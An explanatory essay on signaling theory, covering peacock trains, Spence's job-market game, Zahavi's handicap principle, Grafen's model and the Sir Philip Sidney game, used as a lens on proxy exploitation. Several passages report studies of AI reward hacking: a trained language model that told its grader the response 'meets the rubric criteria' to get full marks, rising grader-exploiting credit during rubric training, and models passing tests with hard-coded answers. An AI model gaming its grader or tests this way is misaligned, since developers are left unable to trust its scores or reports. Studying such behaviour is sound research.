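# Costly and honest signaling theory as a check on the exploitation of proxies

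## Why a rewarded proxy invites faking, and what an honest signal is

Signaling theory is the study of how one party can learn something hidden about another from what the other displays. It developed in economics and biology during the 1970s from questions such as how an employer can tell an able applicant from a weak one, or how a female bird can tell a healthy male from a sickly one. The employer and the female bird see only a proxy for the quality they care about, and the applicant and the male bird gain from making a good impression whether or not they deserve it. People who train AI systems face a similar problem because they too reward what they can measure.

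### Two examples

Peacocks gather at display grounds called leks, where a female looks over several males and mates with one. In one population, females chose the male with the most elaborate train among those they had sampled. *Experimental and natural changes in the peacock's (Pavo cristatus) train can affect mating success* (Petrie and Halliday, 1994) took this result as the starting point for its experiments. Since the male provides no obvious resources, a common explanation is that females use the train as a proxy for the quality of the chicks he will father. Petrie tested this in a controlled breeding experiment, published as *Improved growth and survival of offspring of peacocks with more elaborate trains*. *Peahens prefer peacocks displaying more eyespots, but rarely* (Dakin and Montgomerie, 2011) confirmed that cutting 20 or more eyespots from a train matters to females. But nearly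 all adult males in feral flocks have about 165 to 170 eyespots, and most of the variation comes from broken or lost feathers, so eyespot count, at least, can seldom determine which male a female chooses in nature.

In the AI case, the display is text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small language models to answer open-ended questions in science and medicine. Another language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and training pushed the answering model toward higher scores. One task asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. A trained model replied that it had presented the derivation, that the answer ran to at least 7,000 words, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The grader gave it full marks, 1.000. A model with a different first stage of training wrote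 out actual formulas and got 0.648.

After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of the first model's responses. Wang and colleagues then had the same grader regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for bare claims of correctness. The model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

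*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes cases like these in the same four terms. A regulator is the part of a system that gives feedback to other parts, called agents, to try to bring about some state, called the goal. A proxy is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. The title's dead rats come from Hanoi, where French officials in 1902 paid residents for each rat they killed, and later for each tail.

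| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate choice | Peahens | Offspring quality | Peacocks | The train |
| Training on a rubric | The training procedure and its grader | Good answers | The model's possible ways of answering | The grader's score |
| Hiring | The employer | Productive staff | Applicants | Education |
| Hanoi, 1902 | The colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Rat tails |

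The scheme does not require awareness. A peahen can act as if she were choosing for her offspring's fitness without representing it, and the "agents" in the AI row are only candidate strategies that training strengthens or weakens according to their score.

John and colleagues doubt that a regulator can often drop the proxy and reward the goal itself. Many goals can't be observed at reasonable cost (nobody could run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats), no regulator can foresee every consequence of what agents do, and choosing consistently between options means ranking them on a single scale.

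The paper's causal diagram sorts agents' actions by whether they affect the goal, the proxy, or both. In Hanoi, keeping rats out of food stores would advance only the goal, while killing a rat and handing in its tail advanced both. Cutting the tail off a live rat or breeding rats for their tails raised only the proxy, and breeding also harmed the goal.

The officials meant the bounty to encourage killing. But it pays the same for a tail however a resident gets it, so a resident who wants the money compares methods by tails per hour. Suppose an hour of hunting yields five tails and an hour of breeding yields twenty. The breeder earns four times as much, and an hour spent protecting food stores earns nothing. Effort therefore shifts from actions that serve the goal, whether or not they also serve the proxy, to actions that serve only the proxy. John and colleagues note that proxy-only actions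 tend to take less effort in practice, which makes sense because they don't have to accomplish anything else. The shift can also happen without anyone intending it. If agents vary at random and the regulator keeps those that score highest on the proxy, selection will favor the low-effort methods too.

This pressure arises when feedback on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that they can improve the proxy without advancing the goal. If the proxy does drift away from the goal, the result is proxy failure, but the pressure does not guarantee this. A firm whose performance measures stop tracking its profits may go bankrupt or change the measures, and some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents cannot improve the proxy without advancing the goal.

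The harm depends on what the proxy leaves out. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy counts only some of the features that matter. Suppose two features, x and y, have true value x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is highest when both are about 3.32. A regulator that can measure only x, and maximizes it, ends with x near 4.25 and y at zero. True value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if both started at 2. In this model the features missing from the proxy always end at their lowest possible level, but whether the overall result is worse depends on the starting point and on how low that level is.

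### Reward signals and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scorer gives it a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the ground-truth reward, which would define exactly what the developers intend, from the proxy reward they use because the ground truth is so hard to specify. Training raises the average proxy reward, and developers assume the ground-truth reward will rise with it. The proxy may come from a model of human preferences, an AI grader or, in mathematics and coding, a mechanical check such as running tests, which is called a verifiable reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behavior that maximizes the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the objective. *Robust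 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives standard examples, including a program in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race, and language models that pass software tests with hard-coded answers.

The shift that the causal diagram predicts is visible in a single training run. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap grader and, every 20 steps, had a stronger model grade its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger grader costs about twenty times as much, which is why nobody trains on it at every step. Both scores rose until about step 240, as expected while the model is finding actions that serve both the goal and the proxy. Then the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the cheap grader's kept rising to 72%. The stronger grader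 is also only a proxy, though a better one, but a constant bias in either grader could not make one score fall while the other rose.

A better grader narrows the gap between the rewarded proxy and actual quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the criteria newly credited to a model were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Even with the strong grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined, much as Neth's discussion of unmentioned features would suggest.

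### What makes a signal honest

Biologists use the word "signal" more narrowly than most people do. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* follows John Maynard Smith and David Harper in defining a signal as a trait that alters the behavior of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A cue also carries information, but it did not evolve to do so. For example, an owl can locate a mouse by its rustling in dry leaves, though mice did not evolve to rustle.

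A signaler produces a signal, and a receiver responds to it. Quality is the hidden property of the signaler that the receiver wants to know. Honesty is easy to explain when both want the same outcome, but harder to explain when their interests conflict. In that case, signalers of every quality benefit from a favorable response, while the receiver benefits only from responding favorably to high-quality signalers.

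An honest signal lets the receiver infer the signaler's quality, whatever the signaler intends. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) describes this as a correlation between quality and the intensity of the signal. Honesty lasts only if it is an equilibrium, a state in which neither party gains by changing its strategy alone. At a separating equilibrium, signalers of different quality send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. At a pooling equilibrium, they all send the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing about quality from it. Mixtures of the two give the receiver partial information.

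### Spence's job-market game

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of how a separating equilibrium can hold. He asked what an employer could learn from an applicant's education even if education made no one more productive. In a simplified version of his game, applicants are either able or less able. The employer cannot see which is which, but gains by accepting able applicants and loses by accepting less able ones. Acceptance is worth V = 10 to either type. Each applicant may first obtain a certificate, which costs an able applicant 2 and a less able one 12, counting time and effort as well as money.

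Suppose the employer accepts everyone with a certificate and nobody without. An able applicant who gets one ends up with 10 − 2 = 8, against 0 for staying away, and so gets it. A less able applicant would end up with 10 − 12 = −2, and so does not. Every certificate the employer sees then belongs to an able applicant, which gives the employer no reason to change the rule. In general, writing c for the cost to each type, the able signal if V − c(able) > 0 and the less able abstain if V − c(less able) < 0. Together:

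c(able) < V < c(less able)

The certificate separates the two types only when the value of the job, V, lies between their costs of getting it, which here means 2 < 10 < 12. If the job were worth 15, the less able would gain 3 by getting the certificate too, and if it were worth 1, nobody would get it. If the certificate cost both types the same, no value of V could separate them. A high cost is not enough by itself either. With costs of 8 and 9 and a job worth 10, everyone would still get the certificate, even though it would use up most of the job's value.

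Three notions of cost are easy to confuse in this game. The equilibrium cost is what an honest signaler pays, which is 2. The marginal cost is the extra cost of making the signal slightly stronger. With only two options, it is the cost of getting the certificate, which is 2 for an able applicant and 12 for a less able one. The cost of cheating is the 12 that a less able applicant would pay to pass for an able one, though nobody pays it at the honest equilibrium. Much of the later argument in biology is about which of these costs keeps a signal honest.

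Spence's own version lets the amount of education vary. Workers have a productivity of 1 or 2, and the employer pays each worker the productivity it expects. Acquiring y units of education costs less productive workers y and more productive workers y/2. If the employer pays 2 to workers with at least y* units and 1 to the rest, reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. The condition becomes y*/2 < 1 < y*, or 1 < y* < 2. Any threshold in that range separates the two groups, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only increases the cost to the more productive workers. When the two groups are equally large, both would be better off with no signal and a flat wage of 1.5.

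Meeting the condition makes honesty possible but not certain. If the employer ignores certificates, no one has a reason to buy one, which is also an equilibrium. Spence also describes a market in which everybody acquires the same education because employers assume that anyone without it is less productive. The requirement persists even though employers learn nothing from it about which workers are more productive.

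Generative AI has recently weakened a signal of this kind. Writing a cover letter for one particular job used to take effort, and employers on the platform Freelancer.com could learn something about applicants from it. In the terms of the game, a tool that writes the letter lowers the cost of cheating from 12 to below 10. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after such a tool appeared on the platform, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories. Galdin (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used an estimated model of the platform to simulate a market where written applications carry no information. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

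Signaling theory offers four answers to why signals often stay honest, or seem to, when signalers and receivers have conflicting interests. The biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle holds that a signal is reliable because it is costly to the signaler. Penn and Számadó (2019) reject this principle in *The Handicap Principle*. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that honesty depends on better signalers facing a better trade-off between costs and benefits, so that cheating is not worthwhile, whatever the cost to honest signalers. Some signals, which biologists call indices, may need no such incentive, because a physical constraint ties them to quality and makes them impossible to fake. The least hopeful answer is the proxy treadmill, in which honesty never lasts because signalers find a way to fake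 whatever earns a reward, and receivers respond by raising the standard or adding new proxies.

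## The view that signals are honest because they are costly: Zahavi and Grafen

### A test that the male has to survive

Darwin explained ornaments such as the peacock's train by the advantage they bring in mating, but he did not explain why females prefer them. Ronald Fisher suggested in 1930 that such a preference could reinforce itself. Once females prefer long tails, a female who mates with a long-tailed male has long-tailed sons, whom the next generation of females will also prefer, and tails can keep getting longer even after their length no longer indicates health. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, doubted that such a preference could last. He argued that females judge males by voice, color, movement and form together, so a female who kept choosing by one exaggerated trait unrelated to quality would get a worse mate than females who ignored it.

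Zahavi proposed instead that the ornament works as a signal because it harms the male. A long, bright train attracts predators and makes escape harder, so a male who survives with one has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed. Females who prefer the longest trains therefore choose among the best males. Zahavi conceded that an equally good male without a train would make a better mate, but females can't recognize him. Males spend time and energy and run risks, and females have sons who carry the same burden. Zahavi expected the preference to last as long as females gained more from the assurance of quality than they lost by mating with a handicapped male. He called the handicap "a simple way to exclude bluff", whereas a marker linked to quality only by genetic accident could lose that link and appear on poor males.

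The argument also predicts that a handicap should test the abilities that matter to the receiver, and so should make the species' main ecological problems harder. Zahavi pointed to warblers that sing in the open and to lekking birds that dance every day in the same exposed places, which would be a poor way to behave if they only needed to announce where they are. Kittiwakes, a kind of gull, fight ferociously for nest sites at the center of the colony while well-protected sites elsewhere are empty, and the birds that win central sites breed more successfully. Zahavi offered these cases as another way to look at known facts, not as proof.

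In later work Zahavi went further and argued that waste is what makes a signal reliable. Penn and Számadó quote a 1997 book that Zahavi wrote with Avishag Zahavi: "The investment – the waste itself – is just what makes the advertisement reliable". On this view an efficient signal would be unreliable, because any individual could produce it. Natural selection normally removes waste, so Zahavi proposed a separate process, "signal selection", that favors it. Penn and Számadó reply that using resources to win mates is an investment even if it shortens the male's life, since selection favors lifetime reproduction, not survival for its own sake. That seems right, and it removes the need for a second kind of selection. But a male might still have to use far more resources than it would take to be noticed, and a model is needed to determine whether he must.

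### Why theorists first rejected it

A small calculation shows the trouble with the 1975 argument. Suppose that half the males are good and survive to breed with probability 0.8, while the other half are poor and survive with probability 0.4. Good males then outnumber poor ones two to one among the survivors. If some males of both kinds have a train that halves their chance of survival, their probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.2, and the ratio among survivors with trains is still two to one. The train kills half of the males carrying it who would otherwise have lived, but a female learns nothing about a male's quality from the fact that he survived with one.

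If the train instead lowers every male's chance of survival by 0.3, to 0.5 for good males and 0.1 for poor ones, good males outnumber poor ones five to one among the survivors with trains, and a female does learn something from the train. But if offspring simply take after their father, the sons of a male with a train survive with an average probability of 0.43, against 0.67 for the sons of a male without one. Daughters who inherit the father's quality but do not grow the train survive with a probability of 0.73, against 0.67, which is far too small a gain to offset the sons' lower survival.

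This calculation leaves out the sons' own success in attracting mates. Including it would bring back Fisher's process. Proper genetic models gave much the same result, as Penn and Számadó recount. Davis and O'Donald found in 1976 that any advantage to choosy females soon disappears. John Maynard Smith's version, in which only sons grow the ornament, did not work either. In a third model, by Bell, a handicap could alter the course of Fisher's runaway process but could not do what Zahavi wanted. Richard Dawkins objected that if females favored costs as such, selection ought to produce males with one leg and one eye.

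The verdict on the handicap principle became somewhat more favorable in the 1980s. *Sexual Selection: The Handicap Principle Does Work -- Sometimes* identified two conditions under which handicaps and the preference for them can become exaggerated together. One is that the ornament directly reveals good genes. The other is that the effects of the handicap and of the genes for viability do not just multiply, as when a train subtracts a fixed amount from survival instead of halving it. Even then, the handicap principle could not by itself start a preference while the handicap was rare.

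Zahavi had already answered the critics differently in *The Cost of Honesty* (1977), objecting that their models treated the handicap as a fixed burden. Antlers and breeding plumage depend on an animal's condition, and young or weak individuals often grow smaller ones or none. Zahavi also thought it reasonable to assume that a handicap of the same size is less costly for high-quality and experienced individuals. An individual that grew a larger one than its condition could support would die, and as long as the rest stayed honest, the cost of honest advertising could be very small. This small cost is hard to reconcile with the later insistence on waste.

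Maynard Smith eventually identified the same point. In a conversation with Dawkins recorded in 1997, Web of Stories' *How Alan Grafen proves Zahavi's Handicap principle*, he explained that his own model had made the handicap equally costly for good and bad males, and that this was crucial to whether it worked. He recalled that Zahavi had not been able to identify the problem. *The Cost of Honesty* does contain the missing assumption, but only in a single sentence, and it does not specify how much lower the cost must be for better males.

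### Grafen's model

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, supplied the missing theory by leaving genetics aside and treating the problem as a game. Each male has a quality q, which he cannot change and females cannot see. He chooses a level of advertising a, from which a female estimates his quality as p. The male's strategy is a rule A(q) that gives a level of advertising for each quality, and the female's is a rule P(a) that gives an estimate for each level of advertising. She loses fitness if she estimates too high or too low, so her best estimate is p = q. The male "chooses" only in the sense that natural selection could have produced a different rule.

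A male's fitness, w(a, p, q), depends on all three quantities. Write w₁ for the rate at which fitness changes as advertising rises while p and q stay fixed, and w₂ for the rate at which it changes as the estimate rises while a and q stay fixed. Grafen's conditions are:

- w₁ < 0: advertising is costly in itself.
- w₂ > 0: a male gains when females think better of him.
- −w₁/w₂ falls as q rises: the marginal cost of advertising, divided by the marginal benefit of a higher estimate, is smaller for better males.

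With some technical assumptions, such as a quality range without gaps, these conditions are enough for an honest equilibrium to exist. If a male advertises slightly more, his fitness changes at the rate w₁ + P′(a)·w₂, where P′(a) is the rate at which the females' estimate rises with advertising. At his best signal this rate is zero, so P′(a) = −w₁/w₂. Females estimate correctly at the equilibrium, so P(a) can replace both p and q on the right-hand side. The result is a differential equation for P alone, and solving it gives the equilibrium. The solution starts from the worst male, of quality q0, who advertises at the minimum level a0 because females will rank him last anyway and he gains nothing by advertising more.

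Grafen's worked example is

w = pʳ · qᵃ

Here q is the male's chance of survival before he advertises, a number between 0 and 1, and raising it to a higher power a makes it smaller. A male who survives gets mates in proportion to pʳ. The constant r measures how strongly females discriminate, roughly as if each chose the best of r + 1 males at random. Taking logarithms gives ln w = r·ln p + a·ln q, so the male's condition becomes r·P′(a)/P(a) + ln q = 0. Replacing q with P(a) leaves an equation in which ln P changes at the rate −(ln P)/r. Its solution is ln P(a) = ln q0 · e^(−(a − a0)/r), and solving that for a gives the honest strategy:

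A(q) = a0 + r · ln(ln q0 / ln q)

We still need to check that the honest signal maximizes the male's fitness rather than minimizing it. With the females' rule substituted in, ln w changes with advertising at the rate ln q − ln P(a). This rate is positive when the signal understates the male's quality and negative when it overstates it, so his fitness is higher at the honest signal than at any other.

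The table shows some values for a0 = 2, q0 = 0.2 and r = 3.

| Quality q | Honest signal A(q) | Survival with minimum advertising | Survival with honest signal | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.00032 |
| 0.3 | 2.87 | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.00085 |
| 0.4 | 3.69 | 0.160 | 0.034 | 0.00218 |
| 0.8 | 7.93 | 0.640 | 0.171 | 0.08730 |

Suppose that a male of quality 0.3 copies the signal of a male of quality 0.4. Females take him for a 0.4, and the number of mates he can expect if he survives rises from 0.3³ = 0.027 to 0.4³ = 0.064, a factor of 2.37. But raising his advertising from 2.87 to 3.69 multiplies his chance of survival by 0.37. Since 2.37 × 0.37 is about 0.88, his fitness is 12% lower than his own signal would give him. For a male of quality 0.4, the same increase in advertising multiplies survival by 0.47, and 2.37 × 0.47 is about 1.12, so he gains 12%. Grafen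 sets the minimum advertising at 1, which lowers every signal in the table by 1 but leaves both percentages unchanged.

Advertising greatly reduces survival at the equilibrium in this example. A male of quality 0.8 would survive with probability 0.64 if he advertised as little as possible, but he advertises enough to set himself apart and survives with probability 0.17. At equilibrium, survival is lowest among males of middling quality, while fitness always rises with advertising. Grafen therefore warned against testing the theory by looking for a negative correlation between the size of a handicap and the fitness of its owner. The males with the largest handicaps are also the fittest at equilibrium, because they were better to begin with.

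Males must advertise more when females are choosier or when the worst male is of lower quality. If females are choosier, with r = 4 instead of 3, the male of quality 0.4 advertises at 4.25. The effect of the worst male's quality surprised Grafen more. If the worst male has a quality of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same male has to advertise at 6.84, and his chance of survival drops from 3.4% to 0.2%. Each male must advertise enough that those just below him do not gain by copying him, so adding worse males raises the advertising of every male above them. The number of very poor males doesn't affect this result, as long as there are some.

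### From a model to a principle

Besides showing that handicaps can work, Grafen proved a converse, which he called the main handicap result. In any equilibrium where males gain from a higher female estimate of their quality and better males advertise more, females must be estimating correctly, advertising must be costly, and the ratio of marginal cost to marginal benefit must be lower for better males, at least near the signals that males actually send.

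The proof can be put in words. If females were misreading the signal, a different reading would serve them better, so at an equilibrium they read it correctly. If a male could raise the females' estimate of him by advertising more at no cost, he would, so advertising more must cost him at least what he would gain. And if a better male advertises more than a worse one, although both could have chosen either level, the extra advertising must be less of a burden to the better male. Grafen concluded that such signaling necessarily involves waste, "as only costs enforce honesty", and that the costs must be higher for worse signalers. He limited the claim to persuasive signals, where the signaler always wants a higher estimate. Worker bees whose mother mated with only one male, for example, have no conflict over the temperature of the hive, so they can inform each other about it at little cost.

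The verbal summary is slightly narrower than the mathematics. The third condition concerns a ratio of cost to benefit, which can also fall as quality rises if better signalers gain more from the same estimate of their quality, even when the signal is equally costly for everyone. Otherwise, the result resembles a continuous version of Spence's rule for the job-market certificate.

Maynard Smith worried in 1976 about females ending up with handicapped offspring, and Grafen built a second model to see how much this matters. In this model, females care about a male's viability after advertising has reduced it, so they bear the full effect of the handicap. The honest equilibrium still exists, but advertising is less extreme. With the numbers used above, the male of quality 0.4 advertises at 3.05 instead of 3.69.

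Grafen then applied the same three conditions to other signals. A red deer stag challenging for a harem roars to show his reserves of energy, and roaring costs more to a stag with little left. Nestlings beg for food although begging reduces their growth, and an antelope fleeing a lion jumps high although this slows its escape. Grafen claimed only that these explanations are coherent, because zoology "is not an armchair subject" and field evidence is needed to show whether they are true.

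The model also leaves room for some cheating. Suppose a few males have unusually low advertising costs for their quality. They will advertise more than their quality warrants, and females will overestimate them. Females keep responding to the signal as long as it is right on average, so the cheats make it less informative, and the system breaks down if they become too common. The signal works only if low signaling costs correlate with the quality the receiver cares about, and nothing guarantees that they do. Grafen's example is warning coloration. Bright colors deter predators only if distasteful species also tend to be the ones least harmed by being conspicuous in the rest of their lives. Where that correlation is missing, no warning signal evolves.

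Siller (1998), in *A Note on Errors in Grafen's Strategic Handicap Models*, found gaps in Grafen's proofs, one of which has a biological meaning. If the cost of advertising is low enough, the equation for the honest strategy may have no solution for the best males, who would need a signal of infinite strength. Siller imagines a species that advertises by how much of its body is black. Once several of the best males are entirely black, females cannot tell them apart by color, and a second signal can spread among them. Grafen accepted the corrections and called this an interesting additional point that left the general argument intact.

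By then the paper had changed many biologists' minds. It reconciled Dawkins and John Krebs's view that animals signal to manipulate one another with Zahavi's view that their signals must be honest, although the two had seemed incompatible. In Grafen's model, every male would like females to overestimate him, but they estimate him correctly. The paper also supplied a mathematical model in which Zahavi's idea worked. Maynard Smith had been unable to find one but had left open the possibility that somebody else would, according to a passage by Dawkins reprinted in Discover's *Math convinces Dawkins*. Maynard Smith, who had complained of a "purely verbal model" in *Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle*, found some of Grafen's mathematics beyond him but accepted the result.

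Citations of Zahavi rose after 1990, and the handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals. Anthropologists and psychologists extended it to generosity, monumental architecture and religious ritual. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that the field accepted the principle because Grafen misread what his own model shows.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game, and whether honesty is worth its price

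Maynard Smith soon produced a version that needs only simple algebra, called the Sir Philip Sidney game. It is named after the English poet who is said to have lain wounded on a battlefield and passed his water bottle to a soldier with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, Maynard Smith explains that for evolutionary purposes the soldier has to be Sidney's brother, since otherwise Sidney gains nothing by giving. The soldier is either close to death or merely thirsty, and only he knows which. He can signal for the water, and Sidney decides whether to hand it over.

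Suppose the two states are equally likely. Without water, a needy soldier survives with probability 0.1 and a thirsty one with probability 0.7, and with water he survives for certain. Giving the bottle away lowers Sidney's own chance of survival from 1 to 0.8. Each brother values the other's survival at half his own. Sidney would therefore like to help a needy brother, because he gains 0.45 and loses 0.2, but not a thirsty one, because he gains only 0.15. A thirsty brother who asks for water would gain 0.3 in survival and lose 0.1 through Sidney's added risk, a net gain of 0.2. If asking has no cost, he will ask whether he is needy or thirsty, and Sidney will learn nothing from the request. Asking is an honest signal of need only if it costs at least 0.2.

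Maynard Smith noticed that, by the same algebra, cost-free signals can be honest. If the thirsty soldier would survive with probability 0.95 anyway, water is worth only 0.05 to him, less than the 0.1 he would lose through the risk to his brother. He then has no reason to ask, so a request is reliable even if it costs nothing. Requests need to be costly only when the brothers disagree about who should have the water.

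Where they do disagree, honest signals can leave both brothers worse off than no signals. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, compared the honest equilibrium with one in which nobody signals and Sidney decides from the probabilities alone. In the example above, giving water to a brother in an unknown state is worth 0.3 to Sidney on average and costs 0.2, so without signals he always gives. Counting each brother's survival plus half of the other's, the soldier gets 1.4 without signals and 1.2 with them, and Sidney gets 1.3 without signals and 1.275 with them. Sidney would get 1.325 if an honest signal were free, but this gain of 0.025 from the information is smaller than his half share of the signal's cost, which is 0.05.

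The mismatch arises because the cost and the value depend on different things. The cost has to be high enough to stop a thirsty soldier from lying, however rarely soldiers are merely thirsty. The value depends on how often the information changes what Sidney does. If nine soldiers in ten are needy, the signal seldom changes what he does, but it still costs each needy soldier 0.2. Similarly, a few very poor males in Grafen's example are enough to raise the cost of advertising for all the others.

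The result also holds beyond the chosen numbers. Johnstone and Grafen had analyzed a version in which each brother's chance of surviving without the water is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the soldier can send a signal of any strength. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that signaling in this version leaves both players worse off whenever their relatedness is below about 0.816. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so the result covers most realistic cases.

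The honest equilibrium is nonetheless stable. If Sidney expects his brother to signal when in need, he takes silence to mean that his brother is only thirsty, so a needy brother who stays silent to avoid the cost of signaling gets no water. Neither brother can move to the better arrangement alone. The objection therefore does not refute Grafen, who asked only whether honest signaling could persist. It does raise the question of how populations would reach such an equilibrium, and it means that the stability of an honest signal is not evidence that either side benefits from it.

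Bergstrom and Lachmann suggest one way the cost could be lower. If a rare type of signaler makes honesty so costly, the common types could send less costly signals and tolerate the rare type passing itself off as one of them. This can also be an equilibrium, though receivers no longer learn everything. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues offer a more general reply. They attribute the high cost that males bear in Grafen's example to his choice of cost function, in which viability is quality raised to the power of the signal. If the cost instead stayed near zero up to each male's honest level and rose steeply beyond it, honest males would bear almost no cost. That would meet the objection wherever a signal can cost a liar more than it costs an honest signaler, but in Maynard Smith's game the request for water costs both the same.

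## The view that cheating must be costly, not signaling

### Honesty without cost, and cost without honesty

In Spence's job-market game, less able applicants don't get the certificate because it would cost them 12 and the job is worth only 10. The certificate's cost to able applicants doesn't affect that decision. If able applicants found the course so easy that the certificate cost them 0 instead of 2, they would end up with 10 instead of 8, but less able applicants would still lose 2 by getting it, so only able applicants would get it. The certificate would be just as reliable if able applicants enjoyed the course so much that its cost to them was −3, which would leave them with 13.

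Now suppose the certificate costs both types 8. Everyone gets it, so the employer learns nothing, even though each applicant pays four times what able applicants originally paid. A cost at equilibrium is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Spence's condition, c(able) < V < c(less able), already implies this, since it sets a maximum cost for able applicants but no minimum.

Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, brought this point into biology using the simplest possible signaling game. The signaler is in one of two hidden states and sends one of two signals, and the receiver chooses between two responses. Hurd showed that stable communication does not require signals to be costly, even on average, and that "negative handicaps", signals that benefit whoever sends them honestly, can also be stable. A simulation of bacteria in *Cue-driven microbial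 cooperation and communication* has the same structure. Cooperating cells produce a baseline signal at no cost, while liars incur a cost to produce it, and liars either die out or remain extremely rare.

Számadó extended the analysis of such games in 1999. In a passage that Chisausky and colleagues quote, he wrote that a signal should cost low-quality individuals more "in relation to the whole benefit of the interaction", not in absolute terms. That wording covers a case that the verbal summary in Grafen's 1990 paper left out. Suppose the certificate again costs everyone 8, but the job is worth 20 to able applicants, who will be promoted, and only 5 to less able ones, who will soon lose it. Able applicants gain 12 by getting the certificate and less able ones would lose 3, so the certificate separates them even though it costs both the same. The biologist Charles Godfray modeled the begging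 of nestlings this way in 1991. Predators can hear a hungry chick and a well-fed one equally well, but the hungry chick gains more from the food.

A cost too low to stop cheating can still make a signal informative. Suppose the certificate is free for the able and costs the less able only 4. One applicant in three is able, and the employer gains as much from accepting an able applicant as it loses from accepting a less able one. If every applicant got the certificate, the employer would do best to reject them all. But in one equilibrium, half of the less able get certificates and the employer accepts 40% of certificate holders at random. A less able applicant then expects to gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 from a certificate, exactly what it costs. Half of the certificate holders are able, compared with a third of all applicants, so the employer gains nothing by accepting more or fewer of them. Zollman,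 Bergstrom and Huttegger analyzed such hybrid equilibria in 2013.

Honest signals can sometimes be free even where lying costs no more than honesty. In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann found cost-free honest signals in the Sir Philip Sidney game under very general conditions, and these left everyone better off than the alternatives theorists had explored before. Such signals convey less information because signalers in somewhat different states send the same one. Signals that distinguish every level of quality still seemed to require a cost, as in Grafen's model.

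### A continuous signal that costs nothing

Consider a signaler of quality q that claims to have quality p. The receiver takes the claim at face value and the signaler gains p from the response. Making the claim costs (p − q) + (p − q)². The signaler therefore ends up with

p − (p − q) − (p − q)² = q − (p − q)²

A square is never negative, so the best claim is p = q, where the cost is zero. A signaler with q = 0.4 gets 0.40 by telling the truth. If it claims 0.7, it gains 0.7 but incurs a cost of 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39, which leaves 0.31. Claiming 0.1 also leaves 0.31, because the gain falls by 0.3 and the cost by only 0.21. Since every claim is accurate, the receiver has no reason to stop believing them.

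Adding to the cost any amount that depends on q but not on p does not change the incentive to be honest. If the amount is 0.2, honesty costs 0.2 and yields 0.20, while the false claim of 0.7 yields 0.11. If it is −0.2, so that signaling is a benefit in itself, honesty yields 0.60 and the false claim 0.51. In both cases the false claim yields 0.09 less. The equilibrium cost can therefore be positive, zero or negative, and can vary with quality in any way.

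Számadó and colleagues proved the general version in their 2023 paper on trade-offs. They write the signaler's fitness as B + T, where B is the benefit of the receiver's response and T is a "trade-off function". Because T is added to the benefit, a cost appears in it as a negative number. Let p̂ be the response the receiver would choose if it could see the signaler's quality, which in the example is simply q. Honest signaling then requires

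T = D(q) − B′·(p − p̂) − (½B″ + ε)·(p − p̂)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of the benefit at p̂, and ε is any positive number. The formula follows from two requirements. Fitness must be level at the honest signal, so the slope of T has to cancel the slope of B. It must also be at a peak there and not in a trough, which is what ε ensures. The remaining term, D(q), is what an honest signaler gains or loses through T at equilibrium, and neither requirement restricts it. Setting B = p, p̂ = q, ε = 1 and D = 0 gives the example above.

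The requirements concern only signals close to the honest one. Számadó and colleagues do not restrict the higher-order terms, represented by the dots, but a badly chosen term could make a big lie profitable. Adding 3(p − q)³ to T in the example leaves small lies unprofitable, but a signaler with q = 0.4 would get 0.525 by claiming 0.9. The rest of the curve therefore matters too if signalers can jump straight to an extreme claim.

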